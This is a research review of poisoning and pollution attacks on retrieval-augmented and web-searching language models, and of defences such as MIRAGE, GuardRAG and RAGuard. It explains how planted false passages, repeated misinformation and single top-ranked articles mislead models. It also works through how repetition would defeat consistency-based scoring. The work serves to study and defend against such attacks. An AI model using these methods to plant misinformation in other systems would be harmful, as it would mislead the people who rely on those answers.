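| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| TrustRAG | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.43 | 78.00 |

RAG without a defence scored 85.32 on clean passages, so MIRAGE recovered most of the loss at half pollution. Without a defence, the newer reader GPT-5-mini scored 54.40 and 37.69, about the same as GPT-4o-mini, so a newer reader alone did not solve the problem.

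Under full pollution, MIRAGE rejected the retrieved text for every question, so the model answered from its training. Its lead of about two points over the system with no retrieval cannot come from better use of evidence, and the researchers point to a more cautious prompt. Rejecting the text helps only where the model can answer correctly without it. On questions about people's lives, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.53 with clean passages and 58.99 without retrieval, while MIRAGE scored only 61.87 under full pollution.

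It is also unclear how MIRAGE recognised the fully polluted sets. Removing the check for contradictions lowered the score by only 3.8 points, but removing the requirement for two websites lowered it by 20.7. The larger drop is odd because the false passages were rewritten from pages on many websites. The rewriting may have removed their web addresses. The prompt for the rewriting model forbade addresses in the text, and MIRAGE labels any passage without one as coming from an "unknown" site. If the addresses were also missing from the stored data, all the false passages would have counted as a single source, and MIRAGE would have been detecting the missing addresses instead of the errors. A test that kept the original address with each rewritten passage would settle this.

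### RobustRAG and TrustRAG in the same test

RobustRAG scored lower than RAG without a defence, and TrustRAG made little difference. TrustRAG groups passages by the similarity of their vectors to find malicious ones, then uses consistency to try to resolve the remaining conflicts. The false passages in this test were slightly altered copies of ordinary pages, each with its own error, so there was no particular reason to expect them to form a group.

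The test was also well outside the conditions for RobustRAG's guarantee, since half or all of the passages were false. The results also depended on the reader model. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, RobustRAG scored 58.2 to undefended RAG's 46.6 when half the passages were false, and 38.3 to 30.9 when all of them were.

The researchers retrieved genuine passages first and then replaced them with false ones, so none of the false passages had to compete for a place in the search results. The scores therefore measure the effect of pollution once it has reached the reader, but not how often it would get there. PoisonedRAG tested both stages, but with texts that all supported one false answer. MIRAGE's false passages had separate errors, which suits a method that looks for contradictions.

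### When several sources repeat a falsehood

Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat misinformation repeated across sources as trustworthy. In the Fauci question, for example, suppose the search returns two true reports that Fauci hoped for a vaccine at least 70 percent effective, and five planted articles on different websites that all give 50 percent. Each true claim has one other claim supporting it, which adds 0.69 to its score, while each false claim has four, which add 1.61. The true claims also contradict all five false ones, so removing the true claims raises the total score. The five false claims remain, with no contradictions among them, and MIRAGE would then pass the 50 percent figure to the model as a verified claim.

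A vote would fail in the same way, by five to two. Both methods rely on agreement between sources, which is good evidence of truth only when the sources reached their conclusions independently. Five articles by one attacker amount to one source, and so do five honest articles that copied the same mistake.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, make the opposite assumption and treat a tight group of similar passages as suspicious. Their system retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It then groups the rest by the similarity of their vectors and scores each group of three or more:

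suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) × compactness

The system deletes the group with the highest score before the model reads anything. With five PoisonedRAG texts per question, the attack succeeded on average across six language models for 0.8% of items in the Natural Questions set, 4.0% in HotpotQA and 8.0% in MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the system removed all the planted passages it had retrieved and 6% of the genuine ones, and 88% of responses contained the correct answer.

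Jiao and colleagues thus have good evidence that their system counters the kind of repetition that would mislead MIRAGE. But it never removes a group of fewer than three texts, so a single planted text would pass through. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses only one text per question and, with no defence in place, succeeded on at least 85% of Natural Questions items. Nie and colleagues report a similar weakness in TrustRAG, which reduced the success rate of their redesigned attack only from 92.19% to 69.02% with GPT-4o. They explain that the attack needs just one passage at the top of the ranking, so it does not depend on several planted texts agreeing. Treating similar passages as suspect could also harm true answers, for instance when several newspapers print the same agency report about a recent event.

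Other recent defences examine the effect or the content of a single passage. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer once with all five passages and once with each passage left out, then discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty. No attack succeeded in the completed tests on Natural Questions, but those tests used the paper's own synthetic falsehoods, and the paper lists PoisonedRAG as a test still to be done. Repetition could defeat this method too. If four of the five passages give the same false figure, leaving one out would probably change nothing. If only one passage contains the truth, removing it might change the answer most, and the method would then discard it.

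*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break documents into single facts and rate the credibility of each, then prefers facts that are both credible and relevant. It does not count sources, so repetition alone should not raise a fact's rating. But the ratings depend on the model's parametric knowledge, which is weakest on recent events.

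## What happens when systems search a web of false and machine-written pages?

In most poisoning tests, the model reads one fixed set of passages. A system that searches the web can also reword its query, open more pages and compare them. Two 2026 experiments tested how such systems handle false pages, and their results appear to conflict.

### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to write four fictional webs with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The laws, companies and studies in them do not exist, so a model cannot have learned about them in training. As a further check, the researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions.

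Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times with normal search results. They then answered each question ten more times with one false article placed at the top of the first search's results. The true articles stayed available, and the models had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

One question asks for the maximum penalty per violation under a fictional law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a review that does not exist, and attributes the lower figure to an earlier draft of the law. Like the single-text attack by Zhang and colleagues, it gives a reason to disregard the true articles. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the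 false figure.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Normal results | False article first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The false article barely changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question with normal results and 6.61 with the false article. The prompt had already told the models to be sceptical and compare several sources.

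People did much better on a sample of 50 questions from one of the four webs, answering 98% correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur present this only as a check that the questions are answerable. Participants apparently saw each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered the true answer from their first attempt.

The researchers suggest that models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, but they did not test the false article at lower ranks. They call the top position a lower bound on vulnerability, but it is probably close to the worst case for a single article. o4-mini's near-zero scores with normal search results are also surprising, because OpenAI built the model to use tools, and may be due to a problem with the set-up.

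### Misleading pages without a guaranteed rank

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions from the MS MARCO dataset and collected ten web pages for each from Google. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 misleading pages per question. It first drafted a clickbait article, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

The researchers added these pages one at a time until they made up 67% of the pool. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5-nano answered from the results. A more capable model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers.

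With BM25, the misleading pages took 19% of the top ten places, and answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. With the language model as ranker, they took less than 0.1% of the places, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.9%. The misleading pages that BM25 ranked in the top ten made up only 0.5% of GPT-5-nano's citations.

Some of the fall with BM25 may be due to chance. Accuracy with the language-model ranker also varied from round to round, between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though almost no misleading pages reached the top ten.

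It is unclear why the language model ranked these pages so low. It may have detected the errors, or it may have given clickbait a low score regardless of accuracy. If style was the reason, a plainly written false page would get past the model more easily. The redesigned attack by Nie and colleagues, for example, usually got past a reranker.

### Why the results differ

Shah and Ozgur guaranteed that the false article would be retrieved, which is the first of PoisonedRAG's two conditions, so they measured the damage it did once it was at the top of the search results. In the test by Yu and colleagues, pages had to rank high enough to be retrieved, and most did not.

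Those pages were also less misleading than they sound. The judge rated 38% of them correct on the question, compared with 52% of the original web pages. GPT-5-nano changed names and numbers throughout a page, but this could leave the relevant fact intact. Nothing in the procedure made the 20 pages agree on one false answer.

Prior knowledge probably matters too. The MS MARCO questions are about real subjects, and GPT-5-nano may have known many of the answers, though the paper doesn't report its score without web pages. The fictional webs ruled out prior knowledge. In FutureBench, models also repeated planted answers far more often when the questions were about events after their training.

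The two findings are therefore compatible. The first resembles asking about a new or obscure subject when someone has pushed a false page to the top of the search rankings, while the second resembles asking about a familiar subject on a web full of careless spam.

### Machine-written pages without planted errors

Most machine-written text is not an attack. In a second scenario, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5-nano act as a search-optimisation specialist and combine the original pages into new articles, with a prompt that included rare keywords from those pages. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled 81% of the top ten results with BM25 and 80% with the language-model ranker. Accuracy hardly changed with BM25 (68.2% to 67.7%) and rose slightly with the language-model ranker (68.4% to 70.2%).

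This is understandable, because the new articles summarised real search results. The judge rated 67% of them correct, a higher share than of the original pages. But the articles weaken the independent evidence that defences such as MIRAGE rely on, since twenty articles compiled from the same ten pages can all repeat one page's mistake.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated a longer process. They took 200 questions from each of four sets and had five language models of the time each write a 100-word background text for every question. They then added these texts to the corpus. In every later round, the models wrote new texts from the top five search results, and the researchers added those too.

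After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is partly due to the design, since five models produce 50 texts per question over ten rounds, enough to fill every place. The first round is more informative. There were only five machine-written texts per question, but on Natural Questions they filled 81% of the top five places with BGE, a dense retriever, and 34% with BM25.

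Retrieval accuracy, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top results, usually rose at first. With BM25 on TriviaQA, top-five accuracy rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Between the first and last rounds, however, retrieval accuracy fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, while the models' answers stayed about as accurate.

The models' own correct texts came to fill the results for questions they answered correctly. On other questions, their wrong texts pushed out the human passages that contained the right answer. Their scores did not fall because they were already failing on those questions, but a person searching the same corpus would have had more trouble finding the correct answer.

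### Planted falsehoods in the same simulation

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues replaced the first round of texts with five CTRLGEN documents per question, all supporting the same false answer. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the systems then gave the planted answer more often than the correct one. Later rounds corrected this only slightly.

Here the subjects were real and the planted texts had to compete for their rank, as in the test by Yu and colleagues, but every text targeted the same false answer. The harm was much greater, which suggests that targeting explains much of the difference between the two 2026 experiments. The older models may also have been easier to mislead.

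BM25 was the least vulnerable to the planted texts, which filled 18% to 47% of its top five places, depending on the question set, compared with 49% to 74% for the three dense retrievers. Under REIT in the 2023 study, BM25 was the most vulnerable retriever, probably because of how the documents were worded. Unlike a REIT document, a CTRLGEN document is ordinary prose that may use each of the question's words only once or twice, as many Wikipedia passages do.

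In the 2023 study, BM25 showed this resistance to CTRLGEN on the Wikipedia questions but not on the news questions, so the resistance may depend on the corpus having plenty of genuine text on the subject.

### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Chen and colleagues conclude that search systems favour machine-written text, but their comparison is uneven because only the machine-written texts were produced to answer the exact question. They accept that relevance may explain some of the difference. They also cite Dai and colleagues, who found that retrievers ranked a language model's rewrites above the original passages. That is better evidence of a bias towards machine-written style, because a rewrite should keep the content of the original.

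GPT-5-nano wrote the pages in both of Yu and colleagues' scenarios. Each set made up 67% of the pool in its own scenario, but with BM25 the search-optimised pages took 81% of the top ten results, while the misleading pages took 19%. Machine authorship alone cannot explain this difference. A more likely cause, at least for BM25, is how closely the pages matched the question, and language models can easily produce close matches.

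A model may also favour its own writing when it reads search results. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, gave models a set of web pages and asked for ten answers to the same question. They then turned one or more of the answers into articles and added these to the sources for the next round. They used open questions, such as which video games are the best of all time, rather than factual ones.

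A question counts as "collapsed" when all ten answers name the same items or, for questions without such a list, when every sampled pair of answers is a paraphrase. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended this way. The rates were 74% to 83% in the most realistic version, where the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search. In the video game example, all ten answers in the first round mentioned *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did.

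Early in one set of simulations, the model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. When the researchers compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%. They could not tell whether the model favoured its own style or content that matched the answer it would have given without searching.

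Druck and Smith measured how similar the answers became, but similar answers are not necessarily false. On a factual question, a model could make an error, later find it on a published page and prefer that page to better ones. Their results make this plausible, but they did not test it. Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, which has its own tool for tracking chatbots' answers to prompts, and many of their questions would interest marketers. In their question set, a detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as partly or wholly machine-written.

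### One invented article on the live web

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested live systems by publishing an article on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google repeated the claim within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude was either better at rejecting the claim or slower to pick it up.

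Germain wrote this article himself, so this is not a case of machine-written misinformation. He had also in effect created a data void and filled it, because nobody had published a true page on the subject that could compete with his.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that named her champion, but the chatbot she tried to influence still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was untrue.

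Germain told Scientific American that the companies already knew of the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo asked about hot dogs, Google's AI summary no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT dismissed the claim when pressed for real information. But correcting one well-publicised claim does not remove the weakness. During the interview, the presenter searched for the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping, and Google's summary repeated Germain's invented claim about them.

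Google now lists attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google made this change on 15 May 2026 and that it clarifies existing rules without adding new ones.

False websites can mislead experienced researchers as well. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recalls how AI search answers and a real company's fictional website convinced him that he had missed something major in a story. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

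### The Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

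Blocking the sites may not be enough. The Decoder later reported that Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting them but now cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. In the same round of tests, six of ten chatbots repeated a false story from the network about the speaker of Moldova's parliament.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute such results to gaps in reliable coverage, and their own audit, which they call preliminary, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites (UTS, 2025).

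The two audits used different prompts and a different number of chatbots, so the gap between 33.5% and 5% is not enough to establish the cause. The explanations also overlap, because a propagandist has the best chance of influencing a chatbot where reliable pages are scarce. Lawfare describes how false stories fill data voids after fringe outlets repeat the same specific terms across the web.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a more recent audit, done in August 2026, a year after the release of GPT-5. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false claims from China, Iran and Russia and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that the AI summaries above search results may call for more caution, depending on the product.

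The claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the models had probably learned little about them in training and had to rely on what they found. But fact-checkers may have already answered many of the claims by August, so the test is less informative about the first hours of a false story, when a search may find no correction.
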